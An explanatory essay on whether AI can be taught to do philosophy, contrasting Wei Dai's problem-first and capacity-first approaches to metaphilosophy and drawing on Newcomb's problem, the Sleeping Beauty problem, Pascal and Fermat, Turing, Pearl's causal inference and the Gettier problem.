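# Can work on single philosophical problems teach AI to do philosophy?

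## Why AI may need philosophy, and two ways to approach it

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and how to judge its answers. Much as a philosopher of science asks what makes an experiment good evidence for a theory, a metaphilosopher asks whether an argument or an intuition is good evidence for a philosophical view, and what would make it so.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer first known for work on cryptography and digital currency, is the subject's most persistent advocate among people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) starts with a working definition of philosophy as what people do when they face a confusing question and have no established method for answering it. Whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern is a philosophical question by this definition, but how much load a bridge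 can carry is not, because engineers have a method for answering it.

People have left such questions open for centuries and got by. An AI with wide powers is less able to do so, because its actions commit it to answers. Suppose a system divides computing power among programs that may or may not feel anything. However it does this, it will treat them as mattering a lot, a little or not at all, and none of these choices is neutral. Dai fears that a powerful AI acting on wrong philosophical ideas would cause "astronomical waste", the loss of most of the value the long-run future could have had.

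Such errors may also be hard to reverse. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai attributed part of the difficulty to a lack of room for trial and error. Engineers can learn from a design flaw when a bridge collapses, but an AI with a mistaken theory of value can succeed at everything it attempts without any failure that exposes the mistake. One reader objected that only total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, need to worry about astronomical waste. Dai replied that someone who cares only about preventing suffering needs answers to the same philosophical problems, since suffering can be astronomical too.

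More hopeful writers also see feedback as an obstacle. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects that AI could do good philosophy, but says the biggest part of the challenge is that people generally can't verify the answers.

### Five problems

**Decision theory** studies the reasoning behind choices. Its normative branch, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, studies the standards for a good choice. The *Decision Theory FAQ* distinguishes the right decision, which turns out at least as well as any alternative would have, from the rational one, which the chooser has most reason to make at the time. For example, carrying an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain is rational even if the day stays dry.

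Philosophers disagree about what "most reason" amounts to. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by what they are evidence for. The two usually agree, and Newcomb's problem is the standard exception. In it, a predictor with an excellent record has already filled two boxes and left. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. You may take the opaque box alone or take both.

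A follower of CDT reasons that the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there with probability *q*, taking only that box has an expected value of 1,000,000*q* dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. A follower of EDT treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor foresaw. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000. At *p* = 0.99, these are $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

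Followers of CDT therefore tend to leave with less money. They know this, but argue that the predictor pays people for being irrational. When the chooser is a computer program, anyone with a copy of the program and its inputs can run it beforehand and see which box it takes. This weakens the objection that no such predictor exists.

**Anthropics** is reasoning about what to believe or do given that one exists and may be one of several observers in the same situation. A school with one class of 10 pupils and one of 30 has an average class size of 20. If every pupil is asked how big their class is, the answers average 25, because more pupils are in the big class. A pupil who wonders which class they are probably in is doing a mild form of anthropics.

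In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel alike to her. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? One camp answers 1/2, because the coin is fair, she knew on Sunday that she would wake, and she has learned nothing since. The other answers 1/3, because over 1,000 runs there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and about 1,000 after tails, so about a third of her awakenings follow heads. A program running as a thousand identical copies is in Beauty's position without any drug if no copy can tell which one it is.

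**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about facts that follow logically from what one already knows. A shopper who has seen the price of everything in the basket has enough information to work out the total, but may still be unsure whether it comes to more than $50. One can be unsure about the billionth digit of pi in the same way. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what is certain, so a reasoner who obeys its rules perfectly can't be 10% confident that the digit is a 7. But any real reasoner, human or machine, has limited time to calculate and needs probabilities like this.

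**Moral uncertainty** is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, rather than about the facts. Two diners may agree on everything about how a farm treats its chickens, yet one is sure that chickens' interests count for little, while the other thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that they count for a great deal. Learning more about the farm won't settle what the second diner should order.

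An agent's goals undergo an **ontological crisis** when the agent replaces the model of the world in which they were defined. For example, a woman might promise her dying father to keep his soul at peace, then later stop believing in souls. Her promise no longer refers to anything she believes exists. She could drop it or reinterpret it as a promise to honour his memory, but her old beliefs don't determine which she should do. An AI whose designers defined its goal in the terms of one physical theory would face the same problem if it discovered a better theory. As early as 2013, Dai counted this among the philosophical problems that people could foresee.

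### The problem-first approach

One strategy is to work on such problems one at a time and draw general lessons along the way. Dai gave a rationale for this in *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019). The first purpose Dai lists is to learn about the nature of rationality and philosophy, including whether real progress in decision theory is possible and, if so, what people's minds are doing when they make it. On this view, work on a problem also gives metaphilosophers an example of philosophical reasoning to study. Dai's other purposes are more direct: understanding how AI might fail because of a flawed decision procedure, making progress on related problems such as free will and anthropics, and strengthening the foundations of human rationality.

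Dai did not expect to solve decision theory definitively, and wrote the post largely to explain why it was still worth working on, partly because it seemed tractable. A proposed decision theory has to handle many different problems at once, so researchers can recognize progress more easily than elsewhere in philosophy, and they spend less time arguing in opposing camps. Dai conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this.

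The fullest statement of what there is to work on is a list that Dai published the same year, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. It has nine headings:

- decision theory for AIs and their designers, including how agents that can read each other's source code should deal with one another;
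- the ethics of infinite or astronomically large worlds, for instance whether a universe that can carry out more computation matters more;
- the fair distribution of AI's benefits, perhaps even to people who lived in the past;
- whether those who receive the benefits can be trusted to use them well if they rely on their own philosophical faculties;
- metaphilosophy itself: what correct philosophical reasoning is, and how to specify it in an AI's design;
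- forecasting how AI will affect the speed of philosophical progress relative to other kinds;
- how to combine the preferences of several users, or of two AIs that want to merge;
- the nature of normativity, that is, of reasons and obligations, and whether an AI needs to understand it;
- the hidden assumptions about the nature of morality in proposals for aligning AI.

The list drew two objections that still matter. One reader agreed that philosophers could help but wanted them to do almost entirely different work, starting with what it means for a system to have goals. If informed people disagree that much about which problems are important, the choice of example problems looks rather arbitrary. Another reader sorted Dai's headings by how much progress they were likely to allow. This reader rated decision theory highly because work on its sub-problems is worthwhile even without a general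 solution, but put metaphilosophy among the questions that philosophers have answered as far as they ever will, with answers nobody likes.

### The capacity-first approach

Metaphilosophy is one of nine headings on the list, but *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, written a few months earlier, puts it ahead of all the others. Dai argues there that philosophy appears to be a fully general way of solving problems, or at least nobody has shown that it isn't, but that it is very slow. A slow, general tool is best used to find faster ones. Dai thinks philosophers did this when they stopped tackling scientific and mathematical questions one at a time and worked out scientific method and logic. The next step, on this argument, is to work out how to do philosophy instead of tackling philosophical questions one at a time.

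A reader of Dai's post on decision theory asked whether a method that let an AI detect and repair every flaw in its own decision theory would itself be a solution to decision theory. Dai agreed that it would, but thought such a method would be easier to find than a direct solution. Similarly, someone who has to factor a very large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to start trying divisors. The analogy is good but limited, because it assumes that there is an algorithm to find. With factoring, everybody knew in advance that one existed, even if it was slow.

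Dai's second argument is that nobody can be certain a decision theory or a metaphilosophy is free of flaws, but a reasoner that starts out roughly right about how to do philosophy may correct its remaining mistakes, whereas one that starts with a slightly wrong decision theory may stay wrong. Dai guesses that humans are already close enough to correct metaphilosophy for such self-correction to work. It is hard to see what would confirm this, since philosophers seldom come to agree.

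Dai's 2013 post describes three ways to give an AI this capacity. Designers could solve every philosophical problem themselves and program in the answers, but they would have to foresee every question the AI will meet. They could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an explicit method, which Dai calls the white-box approach. Or they could have the AI draw on the minds of human philosophers without anyone understanding what those philosophers do, the black-box approach. Dai thought the white-box approach might be the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried it that nobody had shown it to be superhumanly hard, but was not optimistic about it. The black-box approach is difficult to test or debug because nobody understands the methods it relies on.

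Parts of an explicit method do exist. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the search for reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases against each other until they fit. But this method doesn't specify how much weight to give a persistent intuition that conflicts with an elegant principle, and philosophers who follow it can reach different conclusions. An engineer who wanted to program it would have to decide how to weigh the two, which philosophers dispute.

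The modern form of the black box is a machine-learning system trained on what philosophers have written. Dai's 2019 essay explains why this may fail by comparing philosophy to a "general Turing machine", an idealised computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final output is correct, but it gives no signal that it has stopped, so an observer can't tell whether the current output is final. If philosophy works like this, a system trained to imitate philosophers could match them on every question so far and still settle on different answers in the end.

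Dai then splits philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and they change in unobservable ways through what they read and argue, which affects how they later propose and evaluate. Evaluation looks the easiest to learn from examples, so one might train a model to grade arguments and then search for those with the highest grades. Dai accepts that this could work out well but sees no grounds for confidence, because it leaves out the other two parts, for which training data is scarce or missing.

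Dai wrote this in 2019, before language models could hold a philosophical conversation. Since then, the worry about proposing new arguments has become less convincing than the worry about hidden change. Published philosophy records the arguments people gave, but seldom why someone who found an argument convincing at thirty no longer did at fifty.

Other readers questioned the premise. One held that philosophers are good at asking questions and picking out manageable parts for a science to answer, but bad at answering questions themselves. If so, they have no general problem-solving ability to extract. Another proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they agreed. Dai thought this riskier, because the models might all fail on kinds of questions nobody has thought to ask yet.

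### From puzzles to metaphilosophy

Dai thus supplied a rationale for each approach within a single year. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) recounts the personal history that explains this. Dai became interested in science at about 10, the philosophy of science at about 15, and probability theory by about 20. Probability theory seemed to answer the philosophy of science rather elegantly, by starting with a probability for every hypothesis and updating it as evidence comes in. But there were odd puzzles about copying, forgetting and not knowing which observer one is. Dai and others made some progress on these puzzles but did not fully solve them.

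So at about 25 Dai asked where probability theory comes from. The answer seemed to lie in decision theory. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Decision theory also looked like something AI designers would have to get right. In 2009 Dai contributed updateless decision theory (UDT), which *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* summarizes as doing what one would have committed to before making any observations. But decision theory did not yield a full solution either. At about 35 Dai asked where decision theory comes from and concluded that it comes from philosophers doing philosophy, but what doing philosophy involves was unclear.

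One can read this path as a success for the problem-first approach. Dai arrived at metaphilosophy by working on other problems, each of which, pursued far enough, turned out to rest on a deeper one. Dai now thinks that any nontrivial problem that invites questions about method would also lead to metaphilosophy. The work also revealed difficulties that few people had noticed. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says that decision theory used to have one major open problem and now has many, and lists seven.

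As far as Dai knew, nobody had found a definitive solution to any of the seven problems on the list, and Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. Dai also reports little progress on metaphilosophy and almost nobody else interested in it. At each move to a more general question, about 90 to 99% of the people who had shared Dai's previous interest did not follow. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's June 2026 interview with Dai, still discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with the most important questions about the long-run future.

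One reader of the 2023 post had followed a similar path and then turned back. This reader argued that metaphilosophy is so broad that anyone who thinks hard about anything arrives there by definition, which would make Dai's convergence on it less impressive. The reader added that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so founding a company might clear up more philosophical confusion than thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified that way. The reader mentioned better practical judgement and a clearer sense of personal values, but did not name a philosophical problem that anyone had settled that way. The suggestion that practical work clarifies philosophy is therefore unsupported, though the objection about breadth stands.

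Three separate questions are more useful for judging philosophical work, including a record like Dai's, than the labels "success" and "failure". Did anyone solve the problem? Did the solution, or part of it, carry over to other problems? Did the work show how philosophical progress happens, clearly enough that someone could teach it to a student or build it into a machine? A defender of the problem-first approach can accept an unsolved problem if the answer to either of the other questions is yes. Someone who favours the capacity-first approach cares most about the third question, and will doubt that solving many problems could make up for a no to that one.

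## Past problems whose solutions became general methods

We can judge most easily whether solutions carry over to other problems by looking at old ones, because we have had time to see what people did with the answers. Three of the best cases are a puzzle about an unfinished game, a question about proofs in formal logic, and a contradiction in medical statistics.

### The problem of points

Two players stake 32 pistoles each on a game of chance, and the first to win three rounds will take all 64. They have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. How should they divide the money? The philosopher Brian Skyrms notes that Italian writers had discussed such problems since 1494. The players could divide the stakes in proportion to rounds won, which would give the leader two thirds. But if play stopped after a single round, the same rule would give the winner of that round everything, even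 if winning the game took a hundred rounds.

A gambler, the Chevalier de Méré, put the problem to Blaise Pascal. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat worked out two solutions in *Correspondence on the Problem of Points*. In his solution, Pascal considered only the next round. If the leader wins it, he takes 64. If he loses, the players are level and each should take back 32. The leader is therefore certain of 32 and has an even chance of winning the other 32, so he should get 32 plus half of the other 32, which makes 48, and his opponent should get 16.

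That answer then solves other cases. A player who leads 2–0 will either win 64 or fall back to the position just described, which is worth 48, so his share is 56. A player who leads 1–0 will move to a position worth 56 or one worth 32, so his share is 44. Let V(*a*, *b*) be the share of a player who needs *a* more rounds when the opponent needs *b*. In modern notation, Pascal's rule is

V(*a*, *b*) = ½V(*a* − 1, *b*) + ½V(*a*, *b* − 1),

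where a player who needs no more rounds has 64 and the opponent has 0. This is an expected value: multiply each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Followers of CDT and EDT both do this kind of sum in Newcomb's problem.

Fermat instead counted the ways the remaining rounds could go. If the leader needs two more rounds and the opponent needs three, four more rounds will always decide the game. Those rounds can go 16 ways, and the leader wins in 11 of them and the opponent in 5. Dividing the 64 pistoles in that ratio gives the leader 44 and the opponent 20. Pascal had reached the same division for a 1–0 lead, and he was delighted that their answers agreed.

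The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that it was wrong to count four rounds, since real players would often stop after two or three. Pascal replied that once somebody has won, playing on can't change who gets the money, so agreeing to play all four rounds makes no difference to either player. Pascal himself doubted that Fermat's method worked for three players. Suppose the first player needs one round and the others need two each. If the first wins one of the next three rounds and the second wins two, both have reached their targets, and it is unclear who has won. Fermat answered that the winner is whoever reached their target first, so the order of the wins matters. This gives shares of 17, 5 and 5 out of 27, the same as Pascal's method.

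By 1656 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens was asking correspondents new questions of this kind, including how much of an advantage it is to throw first (*Correspondence of 1656*). The historian Norbert Meusnier (2009) finds some ambiguity in the repeated retelling of Pascal and Fermat's role, which is a reason not to treat 1654 as the moment when the two men invented probability. But the method did spread, without anyone having to define fairness. Pascal needed only the judgements that players in equal positions should get equal shares and that a player should keep whatever he is certain to receive.

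### What a person computing does

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a finite procedure to decide whether any given formula of a standard logical language is valid, meaning true however one interprets its symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis*, this is equivalent to asking whether the formula is provable. Anyone who found such a procedure could have presented it without defining "procedure" in general, but proving that none exists requires a definition, and there was no accepted one at the time.

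The American logician Alonzo Church proposed a definition of computability in terms of a formal calculus of functions, but it did not convince Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, instead asked what a person does when computing with pencil and paper. Turing assumed that the paper is a strip of squares and that the person uses a finite number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. (Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.) The person also has a finite number of "states of mind". At each step, the current state of mind and the symbols in view determine whether the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and whether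 they enter a new state of mind.

A machine can do all of that. One of Turing's first examples is a machine with four states, one for each step. It prints 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, then moves right again and returns to the first state, so it prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. Because a table of such rules can be written as a string of symbols, Turing could design a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and does what that machine would do.

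Turing used the same idea to find the limit he was looking for. Suppose a machine could tell from any machine's description whether it will go on printing digits forever. Then one could build a machine H that goes through all the descriptions in order, picks out those that pass this test, and prints the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. H never runs out of digits to copy, so it should pass the test too. But sooner or later H reaches its own description, say as the hundredth to pass. To find its hundredth digit, it must work out its own hundredth digit, and it gets stuck. So no machine can perform the test. Turing then showed that no machine can tell whether another will ever print a 0, and that a procedure for solving Hilbert's problem would make this possible, so no such procedure exists.

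This proof covers every possible procedure only if Turing's machines do, and Turing admitted that any argument for that must rest on intuition. But other people shared the intuition. Turing also outlined a proof that his definition and Church's define the same functions, although the two look very different. Szabo, in *Human and Machine Computation*, quotes Church's 1937 review, which granted that Turing's version made the link with the ordinary notion "evident immediately". Gödel was later persuaded too. Szabo attributes this to the fact that Turing analysed the human computer directly, including its limitations, while his predecessors had studied how to evaluate a function within a calculus.

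### From Simpson's paradox to causal graphs

The philosopher David Hume traced the idea of cause to constant conjunction: people have always found flame together with heat, so they call one the cause of the other. But roosters regularly crow before sunrise without causing it. In 1913 Bertrand Russell called the law of causality a relic, partly because the equations of physics work equally well in both directions. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) restates both puzzles as questions about how a robot should learn causes from its surroundings and how it should use the causal facts its programmers give it. For example, they might tell it that if the grass is wet, then it rained, and that if someone breaks a certain bottle, the grass will get wet. The robot would then wrongly conclude that if someone breaks the bottle, then it rained.

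Statisticians had met a related difficulty in Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2011), in *Simpson's Paradox*, illustrates it with the recovery rates of 80 patients:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug appears to harm both men and women when each group is considered separately, but to help patients overall. This is because men recover more often than women whether or not they take the drug, and most of those who took it are men. Half the patients are men, so we would expect about 40% to recover if everybody took the drug (halfway between 60% for men and 20% for women) and about 50% if nobody did, which means a doctor should not prescribe it.

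Suppose the same numbers came from a different case, where the first two rows are patients whose blood pressure was low or high after treatment, rather than men and women. The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, so comparing patients with the same blood pressure hides part of its effect. The doctor should therefore rely on the bottom row and prescribe the drug. Since the numbers are identical in both cases, the doctor couldn't use any statistical test on them to find out which case is real. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had shown this in 1981, but declined to explain it in terms of causes because the concept of a cause didn't seem well defined.

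Pearl's answer was to define it. Suppose a machine has two separate components, one described by Y = 2X and the other by Z = Y + 1. If someone forces Y to be 0, the first component no longer controls Y, so we replace its equation with Y = 0. Z becomes 1, and X doesn't change. Ordinary algebra would let us rewrite the first equation as X = Y/2 and wrongly conclude that forcing Y to 0 also makes X 0. A causal model therefore needs a diagram of which variable each component sets, because the equations don't show this. Y is a cause of Z if forcing Y to take different values changes Z. Pearl writes *do*(Y) for forcing a value of Y, as opposed to observing it. If the grass is wet, it probably rained, but wetting the grass on purpose doesn't change the probability that it rained.

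Under three rules, a researcher can validly rewrite an expression containing *do*. Sometimes the researcher can remove *do* altogether, and can then predict the result of an experiment from ordinary observations, without anyone running it. Pearl's example is the old suggestion that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, then measurements of tar are enough to work out how much cancer smoking causes, even if nobody can measure the gene.

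In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) sets three conditions for a solution to the paradox. It must explain why people are surprised, identify the situations in which the reversal can occur, and prove which answer is right when it does. Pearl explains the surprise with a theorem that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. People are surprised because they apply this correct belief about actions to a table that only shows associations. The causal diagram shows which rows of the table to use, and anyone can check this by running a randomized trial on a simulated population and comparing the results.

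The philosophers Dong, Cai and Zhao think it somewhat ad hoc to stipulate that the paradox has to be causal. The disagreement is about why the table strikes people as paradoxical, and a doctor can follow Pearl's advice on which rows to use without settling it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, held up this history as a pattern to follow. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) describes how researchers turned a philosophical question about causes into mathematics, which engineers then turned into software. It expresses the hope that other problems will go the same way. The same hope lies behind MIRI's later work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The 2013 paper also warns that Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that favours simple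 hypotheses, does not quite solve the problem of how to learn from experience, for subtle reasons, although some very able people had claimed that it did. Turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out is evidently hard, even for people who are good at mathematics.

### The analysis of knowledge

Work on the definition of knowledge has gone less well. Many philosophers had accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but most people would not say that he knew it.

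One repair says that the justification must not depend on something false, as Smith's justification did. Critics replied with the case of a driver who sees a real barn and believes it is a barn, unaware that every other "barn" in the district is a painted front. The driver hasn't reasoned from anything false, but seems to be right only by luck. Other repairs and counterexamples followed. Turri writes in *In Gettier's Wake* that Gettier's paper is about 930 words long and has been cited and discussed thousands of times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that there is no general agreement on a solution.

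As a result, almost all philosophers now agree that justified true belief isn't sufficient for knowledge, and agreement on that scale is rare in philosophy. The encyclopedia also credits Gettier with making the question of what knowledge is more precise and more urgent. *Gettier and Justified True Belief*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, rejects the stronger claim that each repaired definition gives a better picture of knowledge. It argues that the repairs keep the assumptions that caused the trouble.

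Those assumptions may be fairly new. Verhaegh's *Justified True Belief* (2025) traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* quotes the philosopher Michael Williams's point that Gettier's problem can't arise unless a justified belief can be false, which the older model of knowledge as deduction from self-evident truths did not allow. If Verhaegh and Williams are right, epistemologists have spent sixty years on a question shaped in good part by one period's idea of what a philosophical answer should look like.

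### What separates the cases

The epistemologists asked for conditions that every case of knowledge meets and nothing else does, which is about as precise as philosophical questions get. Pearl started from Hume's much vaguer question, so the precision of their questions doesn't distinguish Pascal, Turing and Pearl from the epistemologists.

Having a test of success better separates the problems that produced general methods from those that didn't. Epistemologists have an excellent test for failure, since one convincing counterexample refutes a definition, but a definition that has survived so far may still have a counterexample nobody has found. When two people disagree about whether the driver knows that the barn is a barn, they have nothing further to check. Pascal, however, could check his answer against Fermat's count, Turing could check his definition against Church's, and Pearl can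 check his results by running a simulated trial.

The successful solutions also rest on intuitions, but on ones that hardly anybody wants to reject. This fits the philosopher David Chalmers's account in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). Chalmers says that proofs and experiments reach surprising conclusions from premises that nearly everyone accepts, whereas an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can easily deny. Philosophers therefore end up with more sophisticated versions of their old disagreements. The exceptions are mostly negative results, and Chalmers cites Gettier's as an example.

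Pascal, Turing and Pearl also produced formal objects that people could use without caring about the original puzzle. An insurer can calculate an expected value without having heard of the Chevalier de Méré. Nothing comparable has come out of the Gettier literature, although Solomonoff induction shows that a formal object can remain in use beyond its original puzzle without fully solving it.

These differences are much easier to see afterwards. When Pacioli wrote about the problem of points in 1494, there was no second method to check an answer against until 1654, when the solution also came. In 1930 a sceptic could reasonably have said that "procedure" was too vague for mathematics. So someone choosing a problem to work on today can ask whether a test of success exists, but the lack of one isn't enough reason to give up on the problem.

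### Forgotten failures and departed subjects

These three cases are famous because they succeeded. People seldom write histories of puzzles that took years of work and led nowhere, so a collection of success stories is weak evidence of how often such work succeeds. A fairer sample is a list of problems written before anyone knew which would be solved. Chalmers compares two such lists. Of the 23 problems that Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900, about ten have clear solutions and seven have partial ones. None of the problems in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close.

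The comparison isn't entirely fair to philosophy, because Hilbert was choosing targets for future research, while Russell was introducing readers to questions that had been unsolved since Plato. But Chalmers also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments. On only one of thirty topics did a view have more than 80% support, and on 23 topics the most popular view had less than 60%. On Newcomb's problem, 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. Chalmers would like similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, and from other fields, and predicts that they would show much less convergence in philosophy than in the hard sciences. Maslen (2024), in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?*, thinks that nobody can yet answer the title's question.

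Chalmers accepts that philosophy can progress without agreement on its big questions. Philosophers have settled smaller questions, ruled out some theories and found positions that nobody had thought of. Chalmers cites Timothy Williamson, who regards philosophy as a kind of science and holds that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. But small results add up only if people build on them. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes philosophers as having broken their big questions into ever smaller technical ones, as if they relied on one another's findings, although many of them doubt that one should settle a philosophical question on an expert's word. Pascal benefited from Fermat's count partly because he was willing to correct himself in light of it.

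A different objection is that solutions like these take their subjects out of philosophy. Chalmers calls this disciplinary speciation. Once people have a method that answers a question conclusively, the question moves to a new field, and the questions without such a method stay in philosophy. Probability went to mathematicians, computation to computer scientists, and causal inference largely to statisticians, economists and epidemiologists. Pearl, trained in engineering and physics, told an interviewer for 3:AM's *The Causal Revolutionary* that philosophers don't consider him one of them. On this view, philosophy's record looks worse than it is because other departments get the credit for its successes.

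Chalmers partly agrees but says that the new fields often leave the original big question unanswered. Psychologists, for instance, have not solved the mind–body problem. The same is partly true of causation. Pearl says that causes disappear in a model of the entire universe, because nothing is left outside it to intervene, and that the direction of causation depends on which part of the world one chooses to study. This account is enough for a doctor or a robot, but a philosopher can still ask whether causes exist independently of what anyone chooses to study.

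The more serious worry for someone who favours the capacity-first approach is that people learn from the solutions how to divide stakes, write programs and evaluate drugs, but not how to do philosophy. The best evidence against this is Gödel's use of Turing's work. *Computability Course Lecture 1*, a set of slides from the University of Helsinki, describes how Gödel took Turing's analysis of computation as a model and, from 1946, tried to do the same for provability. He borrowed Turing's method rather than his machines, and looked for a formal definition of an informal notion that doesn't depend on any particular formal system. The slides list similar proposals elsewhere in mathematics, such as the claim that the Riemann integral correctly captures the idea of the area under a curve.

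Dai's white-box approach would need a similar account of what a person does when philosophizing. Turing could start from clear cases of a person computing correctly, because people agree about which sums are right. Anyone attempting an account of philosophizing would lack this advantage, since philosophers seldom agree on clear cases of doing it correctly, except perhaps in refutations.

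## Anthropic puzzles recast as decisions

One proposed solution to the Sleeping Beauty problem does not include a probability that Beauty should assign to the coin having landed heads. The two usual answers are 1/2, given by "halfers", and 1/3, given by "thirders". Each follows from a general rule that people also apply to questions about the future of humanity and the size of the universe.

### Two rules for anthropic probability

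Under the **self-sampling assumption** (SSA), you first give each possible world a probability, ignoring the fact that you exist. Then, within each world, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who exist there. Beauty therefore gives heads and tails 1/2 each. If the coin landed tails, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, so she splits that half equally, giving 1/4 to each awakening.

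Under the **self-indication assumption** (SIA), you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers who might exist. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows how this leads to the thirders' answer. Beauty could be waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails, or on Tuesday after tails. Judged from outside the experiment, each awakening has a 1/2 chance of happening, and she can't tell them apart, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. Only one of the three follows heads, so her probability for heads is also 1/3.

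Now suppose someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. Under SSA, the probability that it was Monday was 3/4, and the probability that it was Monday and the coin landed heads was 1/2, so her probability for heads rises to 2/3. But the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and Beauty would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, reports that the philosopher David Lewis accepted this, while Adam Elga, who defended 1/3, argued that heads should be at 1/2 once she knows the day. SIA gives Elga's result, but it also lowers Beauty's confidence in heads from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, and halfers object to that change.

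### The price of each rule

SSA leads to the Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* explains it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn, and it is number 7. That is far more likely if the urn holds ten balls, so if you started with even odds, the probability that it holds ten is now 0.99999.

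If the balls are replaced with people numbered in order of birth, your number is around sixty billion. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and you initially thought these totals equally likely. Under SSA, the probability of having your number is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. The first probability is a thousand times higher, so you should now be 99.9% confident that the smaller total is correct.

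The same reasoning can seem to give people control over chance events. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) describes a case in which Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They firmly intend to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam would be very unusual if he were among the first of billions of humans, so under SSA he can rest and expect a deer. Bostrom accepts that Adam may expect the deer, but not that he causes it to come.

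*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) calls this absurd and gives a plainer example. A device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. If survival would make the total number of people a thousand times larger, a follower of SSA who starts with a 2% probability of destruction ends up at about 95%. They can avoid this conclusion by leaving future people out of the reference class, the group from which they imagine themselves drawn, but it is hard to see why people alive now should be special.

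SIA removes the problem. Before considering your birth number, you treat the 200-trillion hypothesis as a thousand times more probable, because it contains a thousand times as many people you might have been. Taking your birth number into account then lowers its odds by the same factor, so the two hypotheses are equally likely again.

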